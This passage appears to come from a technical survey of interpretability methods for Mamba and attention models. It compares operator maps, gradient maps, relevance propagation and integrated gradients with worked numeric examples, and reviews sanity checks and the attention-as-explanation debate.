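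The perturbation test uses only the order of the pixels, so squaring every score in a non-negative heatmap changes nearly all the numbers but not the result. The test can therefore show that a map ranks inputs usefully, but not that its entries are the weights the layer uses to combine its tokens. The segmentation test measures the mechanism even less directly, because it gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover the object. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, a map that showed this accurately would score badly.

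The result also depends on how the tester removes a pixel. Ali and colleagues suspected that Mamba is more sensitive than a transformer to blacked-out patches, and suggested blurring the patches instead. On another vision Mamba, Kakati and Puhan's method in *MambaLIFT* (2026) clearly beat a rival when they replaced pixels with the mean colour, but only matched it when they used blurring. Ali and colleagues also warned that these measures can compare explanation methods on one model, but cannot establish that one model is more explainable than another.

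### Many matrices give the same output

Even a perfect test of whether a matrix reproduces the layer's output on a given input would not single out one map. Suppose that $y=Ax$, and let $N$ be any matrix with $Nx=0$. Then

$$(A+N)x=Ax+Nx=y$$

so $A+N$ is an operator map as well. There are many such matrices. With $L$ tokens, a row of $A$ has $L$ entries but has to satisfy only one equation, which leaves $L-1$ of them free (unless $x$ is zero, when all are). If the map must be causal, row *i* has $i-1$ free entries.

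In the three-token example, the inputs were (3, 1, 2) and the outputs (3, 3.5, 0.4). Adding (1, −3, 0) to the third row gives (1.2, −2.2, −0.5), and the output is still $3.6-2.2-1=0.4$. A more drastic alternative is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&3.5&0\\0&0&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

On this input, the diagonal matrix reproduces the output as exactly as the unrolled one, but it contains no links between tokens. Dividing each output by the input at the same position gives such a matrix for any input without zeros. Reproducing the output therefore doesn't by itself show that a layer mixes tokens in a particular way, or at all.

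Requiring softmax-like rows does not always work, because sometimes no such row exists. The second output is 3.5, which is larger than any weighted average of 3 and 1.

The freedom shrinks when one matrix has to serve several channels. Let $X$ have one row per token and one column per channel, so that $Y=AX$. An alternative $A+N$ now needs $NX=0$, which means that each row of $N$ must combine the tokens to zero in every channel at once. If the token vectors, the rows of $X$, are linearly independent, only $N=0$ does this. The matrix is then unique, and one can compute it from the inputs and outputs:

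$$A=YX^\top\left(XX^\top\right)^{-1}$$

This needs at least as many channels as tokens. If the example had a second channel with inputs (1, 0, 0) and the same matrix, the alternative above would fail, since (1, −3, 0) gives 1 there instead of 0. Multiples of (0, −2, 1) would still work. A third channel with inputs (0, 1, 0) would exclude those too.

The same algebra applies to transformers. In the language model BERT, an attention head uses one table for all 64 coordinates of its value vectors. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that for longer sequences other tables generally give the same output, even if the tables must look like softmax weights. Softmax weights are all positive and stay positive under a small enough change, and keeping the row sum at one removes only one more dimension. With 128 tokens, each row has at least 63 free dimensions.

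Brunner and colleagues suggested plotting "effective attention", which is the attention weights minus the part that has no effect on the output. It equals the ordinary weights for sequences of up to 64 tokens and diverges from them as the sequence grows. Its entries can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another projection that also makes the weights unique but keeps each row a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) narrows the problem by counting an alternative table only if the head could have produced it from its queries and keys.

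More than one matrix can fit a transformer head's output, so the output alone isn't enough to identify the one the head used. That matrix is still known, because the head computes it. Mamba's state space layer doesn't compute such a matrix, so choosing among the ones that fit requires some other basis.

Mamba's inputs and outputs also constrain its maps the least, because every channel has its own matrix. Each matrix has to fit only a single list of numbers, and $N$ can differ between channels. In a layer with 384 channels, all 384 matrices have this freedom, even if the token vectors are linearly independent. Mamba-2's maps are more constrained because the channels in a head share a matrix. With 64 channels in a head, the inputs and outputs determine the first 64 rows of a causal map if the first 64 tokens are linearly independent, but they don't fully determine the later rows.

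Fixed mixers such as S4 avoid the problem in another way, because their matrix is the same for every input. A researcher can feed in a 1 at position *j* and zeros elsewhere, and read column *j* from the output. This doesn't work for Mamba, because the new input would produce a new matrix.

### Reasons to prefer the unrolled matrix

There is still a good reason to pick $\alpha$. Once Mamba has computed $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ for a sentence, we can hold them fixed and treat the recurrence as a function of the channel's values alone. That function is linear, so only one matrix, $\alpha$, gives the right output for every possible list of values and not just the actual one.

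The entry $\alpha_{ij}$ is then the change in output *i* per unit change in token *j*'s value, with the coefficients fixed. If the first value in the example rises from 3 to 4, the recurrence gives a third output of 0.6 instead of 0.4, which matches the weight of 0.2, whereas under the diagonal matrix the third output would not change.

The unrolled form also uses only quantities that the layer computes, and the same formula holds for every input. A researcher can trace a large entry to its key-like factor, its query-like factor or a slow decay, which isn't possible for the entries of the diagonal matrix. Those entries also become very large whenever an input is close to zero.

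This argument depends on what one holds fixed, and that choice is less obvious for the rest of the block. The gate multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. To get $H$, one holds the gate fixed and treats the state space branch as the variable. One could also hold the output of the state space branch fixed and write the gate branch as a matrix times its input. That matrix would be diagonal, because the gate branch doesn't mix tokens, and it would reproduce the gated output as exactly as $H$ does. $H$ is still the better choice for tracing where information came from, because it describes the branch that moves information between positions.

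### Weights and contributions

Even with the matrix settled, a large weight need not mean a large effect on the output. Suppose that the third row is again (0.2, 0.8, −0.5) but the inputs are (10, 1, 1):

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | |
| Input | 10 | 1 | 1 | |
| Contribution | 2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 2.3 |

Token 1 has the smallest weight in absolute terms and contributes the most.

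The same thing happens in transformers. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write a head's output as $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is here the attention weight and $f$ turns a token's vector into its value vector, then applies the head's output matrix. They propose plotting $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of the vector that token *j* adds, instead of $\alpha_{ij}$.

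Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's heads often put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a segment, although Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the weight and the length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger, and the product stayed small. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but the weights didn't show this pattern. Brunner and colleagues had reached a similar view of the separator using effective attention, since its peak disappeared once they removed the part of the weights with no effect.

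Even true attention weights, which the layer uses, can give a wrong impression of which tokens matter to the output. Anyone comparing them with a pseudo-attention map has to decide whether to compare weights or contributions.

Lengths ignore direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both appear as strong links even though they cancel. ALTI, a later scoring rule for transformers, accounts for direction by comparing the size of the whole output with its size after removing one token's contribution. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the row's total. In the table above, removing token 1 shrinks the output from 2.3 to 0.3, so token 1 scores 2, and token 2 scores 0.8 in the same way. Removing token 3 makes the output larger, so token 3 gets zero, and the final row is (0.71, 0.29, 0). This row looks like attention weights, but it omits the 0.5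 that token 3 subtracted.

Contributions aren't unique either. Within one channel, they are the products $A_{ij}x_j$, so a different $A$ that gives the same output divides it among the tokens differently.

### LaTIM's contribution vectors

In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) extend this kind of analysis to Mamba. They wanted a single map per layer because a model with 48 layers and more than a thousand channels in each would have too many maps to inspect if every channel had its own.

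Their method, LaTIM, follows token *j* through the whole block. The first linear layer transforms the token's vector, and the convolution spreads the result over up to four positions, from *j* to *j*+3. The unrolled matrix gives the weight from each of these positions to output *i* in every channel. LaTIM adds up the weighted pieces, multiplies the sum by the gate at position *i* and applies the final linear layer. The result, $T_i(x_j)$, is the vector that token *j* adds to the block's output at position *i*, and its length is the entry in the map. The map therefore includes both linear layers that $H$ leaves out, as well as the state space layer's skip term, which adds each position's input, times a learned constant, to the output at that position.

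The obstacle is SiLU, which acts after the convolution has summed the parts from four tokens. Applying SiLU to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and then adding. Suppose two neighbouring tokens contribute 2 and −2 to the same position. Their sum is 0, and SiLU(0) is 0, so nothing enters the recurrence. But SiLU(2) is 1.76 and SiLU(−2) is −0.24, so applying SiLU to each part first gives a total of 1.52 instead of 0.

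Pitorro and Treviso nevertheless apply SiLU to each part separately, because this gave a smaller error than the other approximations they tried. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average error was 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the second and 0.57 in the last.

$H$ avoids this problem because $Z$ takes the factor $\sigma$ from the whole sum. In the example, $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so the two tokens get 1 and −1, which add up to the true output of zero. However, a token's share now depends on its neighbours. If the second token sent 0 instead of −2, the first token's share would rise from 1 to 1.76. With SiLU, the pieces can't both add up to the true output and each pass only one token through the activation.

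To get both, Pitorro and Treviso continued training the Mamba-2 while gradually replacing SiLU with the identity function, and the error fell to exactly zero. They then tested the variants on German-English translation, where the map should link each English word to its German source. The alignment error rate measures how much the map's links differ from the reference links, and COMET measures translation quality.

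| Activation | Error in the last third of layers | Alignment error (lower is better) | COMET (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiLU | 0.57 | 0.47 | 83.4 |
| SiLU, with the extra training | 0.54 | 0.46 | 83.6 |
| ReLU | 1.07 | 0.51 | 82.8 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.46 | 83.3 |

Removing the activation made the model only a little worse, so it is an option for anyone who wants a network that is easier to analyse. But the exact map located source words no better than the approximate map of the model with the same extra training. As in the segmentation test, where removing the activation made almost no difference, the score hardly depends on whether the map is exact. The zero error also applies only to the retrained model, so its maps can't be used to measure how misleading the approximate maps are about the original.

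LaTIM did much better than hidden attention at this task. Its alignment error on a set of reference alignments was 0.46, compared with 0.84 for hidden attention, using a 130-million-parameter Mamba and scoring each method at its best layer. It also did better on a synthetic copying task. We can't credit the whole gain to contributions, though, because LaTIM also covers the convolution, the gate and the linear layers.

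### Propagating relevance back from the output

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's prediction instead. Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the score of the predicted class or word and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. This gives one number per input token for one prediction, rather than a token-by-token table for each layer.

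A simple version multiplies each input by its gradient. In Mamba, this does not preserve total relevance at SiLU, the state space layer or the gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold the factor $\sigma$ constant for SiLU, and $\bar A$, $\bar B$ and $C$ constant for the state space layer. The latter three are also fixed in $H$, so within the state space layer each token receives relevance according to its contribution $\alpha_{ij}x_j$. Without the rule for the state space layer, the method's score in a perturbation test on ImageNet fell from 4.715 to 0.144 (higher is better).

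The gate needs a different rule. If it multiplies 3 by 2 and both numbers depend on the input, multiplying inputs by gradients counts the product once for each factor and gives 12 instead of 6. MambaLRP assigns half of the relevance to each branch, whereas $H$ in effect assigns all of it to the state space branch. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried assigning all of it to that branch, the score on ImageNet fell to 3.592. The attribution method of Ali and colleagues scored 2.676. MambaLRP's total still doesn't match the model's score exactly because of biases.

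If the coefficients are held constant, a token gets no credit for changing them. For example, a token can clear the state of everything before it while adding almost nothing itself. Kakati and Puhan's method, MambaLIFT, therefore gives part of the credit to the coefficients. It divides the difference between the model's score for a picture and its score for a reference, such as random noise, into shares. When several factors change together, it divides their joint effect equally among them. The shares add up almost exactly to the difference, but Kakati and Puhan call this "an accounting property" and point out that it doesn't make the division unique or causally valid. When they changed individual mechanisms, the effects did not add up as the shares did.

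## Maps made from input gradients

A gradient map shows how much output *i* changes when input *j* changes slightly and everything in the layer that depends on *j* changes with it, so a researcher doesn't have to decide which coefficients to hold fixed. Within a single channel, each entry is the derivative $\partial y_i/\partial x_j$. Deep learning libraries compute derivatives automatically, so the same few lines of code work for HyperMixer, Mamba and a transformer.

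If tokens have $D$ channels, the effect of token *j* on output *i* is a $D\times D$ block of derivatives, with one entry for each pair of input and output channels, and there are several ways to reduce this block to one number. Suppose there are two channels, and token *j* raises the first channel of output *i* at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at the same rate, so the block's only nonzero entries are 1 and −1. Their sum is 0, which suggests no link. The largest absolute entry, 1, and the square root of the summed squares, 1.41, both show the link but discard the signs.

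### From saliency maps to pseudo-attention

These maps derive from a technique for image classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the score of a class near a given picture by a linear function of the pixels, whose coefficients are the derivatives of the score. For each pixel they kept the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels and called the result a saliency map. Although the network had learned only from class labels, the maps helped to locate objects with an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. The winner, which was not limited to class labels, had an error of 29.9%.

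A saliency map has one number per input position because it explains a single score. For their pseudo-attention maps, Mai and colleagues computed one such map for every output position and stacked them into a table. They differentiated the network's final output with respect to its original input, so the table reflects the whole network. In their toy model, that includes two pairs of convolutions around the mixing layer that also pass information between neighbouring positions.

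A map of a whole network can contain links that no single layer has. Suppose one layer copies token 1 to position 2, and the next copies position 2 to position 3. The network's map is the product of the two layers' maps, by the chain rule, so it links token 1 to output 3. Describing a mixing layer therefore requires differentiating that layer's output with respect to its own input.

### What the operator map leaves out

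For a single layer and channel, the product rule gives the exact relation between the two kinds of map. Differentiating $y_i=\sum_k A_{ik}x_k$ with respect to $x_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=A_{ij}+\sum_k\frac{\partial A_{ik}}{\partial x_j}\,x_k$$

$A_{ij}$ is the entry of the operator map. We call the sum the weight-change term. It measures how token *j* affects the output by changing the weights, including those on other tokens.

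In a fixed mixer such as S4, the weights don't change with the input, so the two maps are identical. They are also identical for an MLP-Mixer that uses ReLU, because a small change in the input leaves each hidden unit's factor at 0 or 1, unless that unit's input is exactly zero. With GELU, the factors vary with the input, so the maps can differ. In the earlier example with two hidden units, the operator map's entry was 1.91, while the derivative is 2.34. In HyperMixer, the maps can also differ because its matrices depend on the tokens.

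The two maps can even have opposite signs. Take the one-number recurrence $h_2=(1-g_2)h_1+g_2x_2$, and let the gate be $g_2=\sigma(x_2)$. If the old state is 10 and token 2 has the value 0, the gate is 0.5 and the new state is 5. The operator map gives token 2 a weight of 0.5. Its derivative is

$$g_2+\sigma'(x_2)\,(x_2-h_1)=0.5+0.25\times(0-10)=-2$$

Slightly raising token 2 adds a little new content but makes the layer forget more of the old state, and the forgetting has the larger effect.

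The derivative is the same whichever operator map $A$ one starts from. Changing $A$ only changes how the derivative is split between the two terms. For example, the diagonal matrix from the previous section has no links between tokens, so any links in the derivative come from the weight-change term.

### The gradient of softmax attention

Attention weights also depend on the tokens, so the gradient map of an attention layer differs from its true attention weights. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, derived the formula. In their simplest case each token is a single number, the score for a pair is $a\,x_ix_j$ with a learned $a$, and the output is the weighted average $\mu_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$, where $P_{ij}$ is the true weight. For two different positions, the derivative works out as

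$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=P_{ij}\left(1+a\,x_i\,(x_j-\mu_i)\right)$$

Each diagonal entry has an extra term, $a$ times the variance of the tokens weighted by row *i*, because token *i* also supplies the query. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives the corresponding formula for token vectors, which has the same parts.

With $a=1$ and tokens 3, 0 and 1, the third row looks like this:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | Sum |
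| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | 3 | 0 | 1 | |
| True weight | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Gradient | 1.14 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 1.71 |

Token 2 has a small positive weight but a negative derivative, because raising token 2 draws weight away from the much larger token 1. The derivative for token 3 is more than five times its weight, because raising token 3 strengthens the query, which moves still more weight to token 1.

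The gap between the derivative and the attention weight has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues consider a token with the value zero. Its scores are all zero, so its weights are uniform. If the tokens are 0, 10 and −10, the first token's weight on itself is 0.33, but the diagonal derivative is 67. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, $\mu_i$ is close to that token's value and the variance is close to zero, so the gradient map nearly equals the true weights.

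Mai and colleagues called the gradient map of their attention model a "somewhat blurry version" of its true weights. The weight-change term and the convolutions are two possible causes of the blur.

Telling the library to treat the weights as constants removes the weight-change term. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) does this for attention, leaving only the true weights and the linear transformations around them. The same step turns the gradient map of Mamba's state space layer into hidden attention. Subtracting the gradient computed with constant weights from the ordinary gradient isolates the weight-change term.

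Ali, Schnake and colleagues wanted to drop the term altogether. In both attention and Mamba, it prevents the products of inputs and gradients from adding up to the right total, and their version without it did better in most perturbation tests. However, that version gives a token no credit for its role as a query. It would reduce token 3's entry in the table above from 0.64 to 0.11.

### One product, three maps

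The difference is easiest to see in a unit that multiplies two tokens, $y=x_1x_2$. Let $x_1=3$ and $x_2=0.1$, so that the output is 0.3.

| Map | token 1 | token 2 | Map times inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator map, token 2 as the gate | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Operator map, token 1 as the gate | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient map | 0.1 | 3 | 0.6 |

Both operator maps are exact, but the gradient map gives twice the output, so it isn't an operator map. Wolf and colleagues remark that a first-order approximation can put any mixing layer into the form $Y=\alpha X$, but such an approximation generally also needs a constant term. Here the approximation is $0.1x_1+3x_2-0.3$.

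If the token a unit attends to is defined as the one that supplies the content, identifying it requires knowing which token acts as the gate. Unlike a Mamba block, a bare product has nothing to mark either token as the gate.

If the most important token is the one to which the output is most sensitive, the gradient map ranks token 2 first. Adding 0.1 to token 2 doubles the output to 0.6, while adding 0.1 to token 1 raises it only to 0.31. But this ranking depends on measuring changes in absolute terms. Increasing either token by 10% increases the output by 10%, and setting either to zero makes the output zero. Token 2's gradient of 3 is thirty times token 1's, but that doesn't make token 2 thirty times as important.

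### Networks that compute the same function

The gradient map of the product is the same whichever token acts as the gate. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made this property a requirement, which they called implementation invariance. If two networks give the same output for every input, a method that assigns credit to inputs should give identical results for both. Gradients meet this requirement because a derivative depends only on the function, and the chain rule gives the same answer whatever the intermediate steps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that a method that meets the requirement must ignore the architecture and every other implementation detail.

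This is reasonable for finding out which words affected a prediction, but it's a serious limitation for comparing mechanisms. Suppose output 3 should equal token 1. One network copies token 1 to position 3. Another puts the sum of tokens 1 and 2 there, then subtracts token 2 in the next layer. The third row of the whole-network map is (1, 0, 0) in both cases, and only maps of the separate layers show that the second network added and removed token 2. Similarly, a transformer and a network without attention that computed exactly the same function would have identical whole-network gradient maps, however differently they worked.

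Trained networks don't agree on every possible input. Training compares their outputs only on data, which leaves the gradient undetermined in directions in which the data never varies. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds taxes paid as a third input, and everyone pays 40% of income. The quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is then zero for every applicant, so adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. But the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look irrelevant.

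Anders and colleagues prove a general version. If the data varies in only $d$ of $D$ input directions, then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all the data but has almost any chosen gradient map. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the chosen map is at most $d/D$. They constructed such classifiers deliberately, but ordinary training leaves the gradient just as free in the directions where the data does not vary. This matters particularly for text because only a finite number of input vectors correspond to tokens, so any sufficiently small change to one of them produces a vector that is not a token.

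So two networks that perform equally well need not have similar gradient maps, which makes similarity more informative than implementation invariance alone would suggest. If both networks have learned the task, their gradients must agree along the data. Agreement in other directions would be evidence that they also generalise alike, but not that they use the same mechanism. Anders and colleagues recommend keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. Doing so protects against manipulation but discards the only part in which two equally accurate networks could differ.

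Two functions with nearly equal outputs can also have very different gradients, even along the data. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) illustrates this with a high-frequency, low-amplitude wave. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

Trained networks are usually much better behaved than this, but training details still affect their maps. Srinivas and Fleuret trained an image classifier with a penalty on large gradients. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 76.60%, while the gradient maps became less noisy and better at identifying unimportant pixels. A noisy or faint gradient map may therefore reflect a less smooth function rather than weaker links between tokens.

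### Saturation and integrated gradients

The gradient can also be near zero for a token that matters a great deal, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Gates saturate in the same way. The earlier recurrence shows this when the old state is 10, the second token has value 0, and another channel of that token, $u$, controls the gate through $g_2=\sigma(u)$. At $u=8$ the gate is almost fully open to the new token, and the state drops from 10 to 0.003. At $u=-8$ the state would have stayed at about 10. Token 2 therefore determines whether the state keeps the information from token 1, yet the derivative with respect to $u$ at $u=8$ is only −0.003. The weight-change term covers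 changes to the weights in principle, but it misses this one because the gate barely responds to small changes in $u$ when it is saturated.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. Instead of differentiating only at the input $x$, one moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to $x$, averages the derivatives on the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

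$$\text{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y\left(x'+t(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

Usually, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral well enough. The values add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at $x'$. For the product of 3 and 0.1, a baseline of zero gives each token 0.15, half of the output. In a layer with fixed weights, the same baseline gives $A_{ij}x_j$, the contribution from the previous section.

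The method also works for sequences. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to every output word of a translation model, and the resulting table linked "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning". The network was so nonlinear that the calculation took 100 to 1,000 steps.

The result depends on the baseline. In the gate example, moving $u$ from −8 to 8 gives it a credit of −9.99, while starting from zero gives −5.00. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros, though they acknowledge it isn't a valid input. Integrated gradients solve saturation, but they are implementation-invariant, so they can't tell apart two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues also say they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

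### Comparing a trained network with a random one

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

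Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and from gradients multiplied by the input, but the signs had changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map was about zero. Most of the recognisable structure came from the picture itself, because both methods multiply the gradient by it.

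The same control is useful for pseudo-attention because, even before training, Mamba has a triangular map whose entries tend to shrink with distance, and a HyperMixer with tied matrices has a symmetric operator map.

Later work made the tests look less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise scores extremely well on the usual measure of change, because one noisy map doesn't resemble another. They also noted that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers ignore part of a picture, an accurate map should ignore it both before and after randomisation. When they blurred parts of the picture and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*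 (2021) found that methods with unmodified gradients are sensitive to random weights, but suggested that this may be partly because random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. Changing under randomisation is therefore a fairly easy test for a plain gradient map to pass.

The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observed that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so both a trained and a random network may reasonably highlight it. They built tasks with a known correct map that differed from what a random network would highlight. In one, each picture contained two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks and highlighted the right object. Yona and Greenfeld concluded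 that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, and suggested comparing methods on tasks like these instead.

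## Setting a pseudo-attention map beside true attention weights

The claim that Mamba's maps resemble a transformer's is based mainly on pictures. Ali and colleagues plotted hidden attention from a 130-million-parameter Mamba next to attention weights from Pythia-160m, a transformer trained on the same text. They did the same for a small vision Mamba and DeiT-Tiny. They showed the first 64 tokens at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth, and judged that the matrices "appear to be similar". In both architectures, links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers, and the image models had bands parallel to the diagonal.

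Wolf and colleagues made the same kind of plot for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, RWKV and Griffin, using a 32-token prompt. They also saw similarities and some differences. RWKV's maps had distinct horizontal tiles, while Mamba's looked more continuous. Both groups compared these matrices by eye.

The bands come from the order of the patches. In a picture cut into 14 rows of 14 patches, each patch comes 14 positions after the one directly above it, so a layer that links vertical neighbours has a band 14 places from the diagonal. This is a real but modest similarity, since an ordinary convolution over the picture would have the same band.

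### Two scales in one figure

The plots don't show the same quantity for both architectures. The transformer's rows have gone through a softmax. For the other models, both groups took absolute values and applied min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest entry and divides by the range, so that everything lies between 0 and 1. They did this to make the plots clearer. In the three-token matrix from the earlier sections, the absolute values run from 0 to 2, so the scaling halves them:

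$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&2&0\\0.2&0.8&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0\\0.25&1&0\\0.1&0.4&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The third row becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.25), losing its negative sign, and its total changes from 0.5 to 0.75. Each of the six nonzero entries could have had either sign, so 64 matrices give this same picture, as does any multiple of one of them.

The scaling also makes every entry's brightness depend on the largest entry. If the 2 in the second row were 20, the third row would become (0.01, 0.04, 0.025) and look almost blank, although the third output had not changed. Scaling can also exaggerate entries, and Ali and colleagues caution that some columns that look diffuse in their plots have little activity in practice.

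Applying a softmax to both models' rows would not solve the problem:

| Third row | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator map | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute values, min-max scaling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Absolute values, divided by their total | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1 |

Token 3 ranks second by absolute value but last after a softmax. A softmax suits scores, where a very negative number means "ignore this token". In an operator map, zero means "ignore", and −0.5 is a fairly strong link.

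### Averaging and rollout

Ali and colleagues average the small vision Mamba's 384 tables per layer into one before applying rollout or attribution. Mamba's weights can cancel in this average because they can be negative, unlike attention weights.

Entries from different channels cancel less than one might expect, because all channels share $B$ and $C$, and the step size and decay are always positive. On the diagonal, where there is no decay, an entry therefore has the same sign in every channel. If the state is a single number, this is true of every entry in the table.

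An entry can have opposite signs in different channels when the state has several numbers that fade at different rates. Suppose the state has two numbers, whose products $C_iB_j$ are 1 and −0.8. In one channel, 0.9 of the first and 0.1 of the second remain at position *i*, so the entry is $0.9-0.08=0.82$. In another channel these fractions are swapped, and the entry is $0.1-0.72=-0.62$. The average is 0.10, which suggests a weak link although the link is strong in both channels.

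In the fuller map of Wolf and colleagues, averaging over channels can cancel more of the entries, because each channel also has its own convolution filter and gate, which can be negative. If the signs in 384 channels were independent, entries of size 1 would typically average to about 0.05 in magnitude. An averaged map can therefore reflect how often the channels agree in sign as much as how strong their links are.

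Attention rollout then multiplies the averaged tables across layers. In a transformer, adding the identity matrix for the skip connection raises each row's sum from one to two, and halving the result brings it back to one. The product of such tables also has rows that sum to one, so each entry is the fraction of a late position that would come from an early token if only the attention weights mattered.

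For Mamba, Ali and colleagues add the identity but don't normalise the rows. If two successive layers both had the three-token matrix, rollout would give

$$(I+A)^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\2.5&9&0\\0.9&2.8&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows sum to 4, 11.5 and 3.95, whereas two softmax tables would give 4 in every row, so the entries are no longer shares of a fixed total. The negative weight has disappeared because adding the identity turned −0.5 into 0.5 before the multiplication. In a transformer, the skip connection and the attention table always count equally, but in Mamba their balance depends on the size of the map's entries. A rollout heatmap can still rank patches usefully, and Mamba's did well in the segmentation test, but rollout values aren't comparable between the two models.

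### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even with perfect scaling, a match would be only as informative as the attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these weights show which words a prediction depends on. They compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after removing one word, and often found no correlation. They also shuffled the weights of trained models and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the prediction. Very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction.

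Most of the models in this debate were text classifiers rather than transformers, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. An LSTM read the text in both directions, and a single attention mechanism combined its states. The weight on position 5 therefore applies to a state that already contains information about the neighbouring words. Some disagreement between the weights and the gradient is also unsurprising, because the two differ by the weight-change term even in a single attention layer.

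The second result can occur even when the weights accurately describe what the layer did. If two tokens have the values 3.0 and 3.1, any split of the weight between them gives an output between 3.0 and 3.1, so the prediction barely depends on the split.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. In a trained model, the attention weights for one sentence can't be set freely, because the same parameters also determine the weights for every other sentence. They proposed training a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention, and found alternatives this way. They also trained models from eight random seeds to see how much attention varies without adversarial training.

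How much training constrains attention weights seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same adversarial method produced different attention for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *The elephant in the interpretability room* describes a training method that makes attention deliberately deceptive by lowering the weight on chosen tokens while the model demonstrably keeps relying on them.

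True attention weights show how a head combined its value vectors, but they don't necessarily show which tokens mattered to the prediction. Even a perfect match with them would therefore not be enough for a Mamba pseudo-attention map to explain Mamba's predictions.

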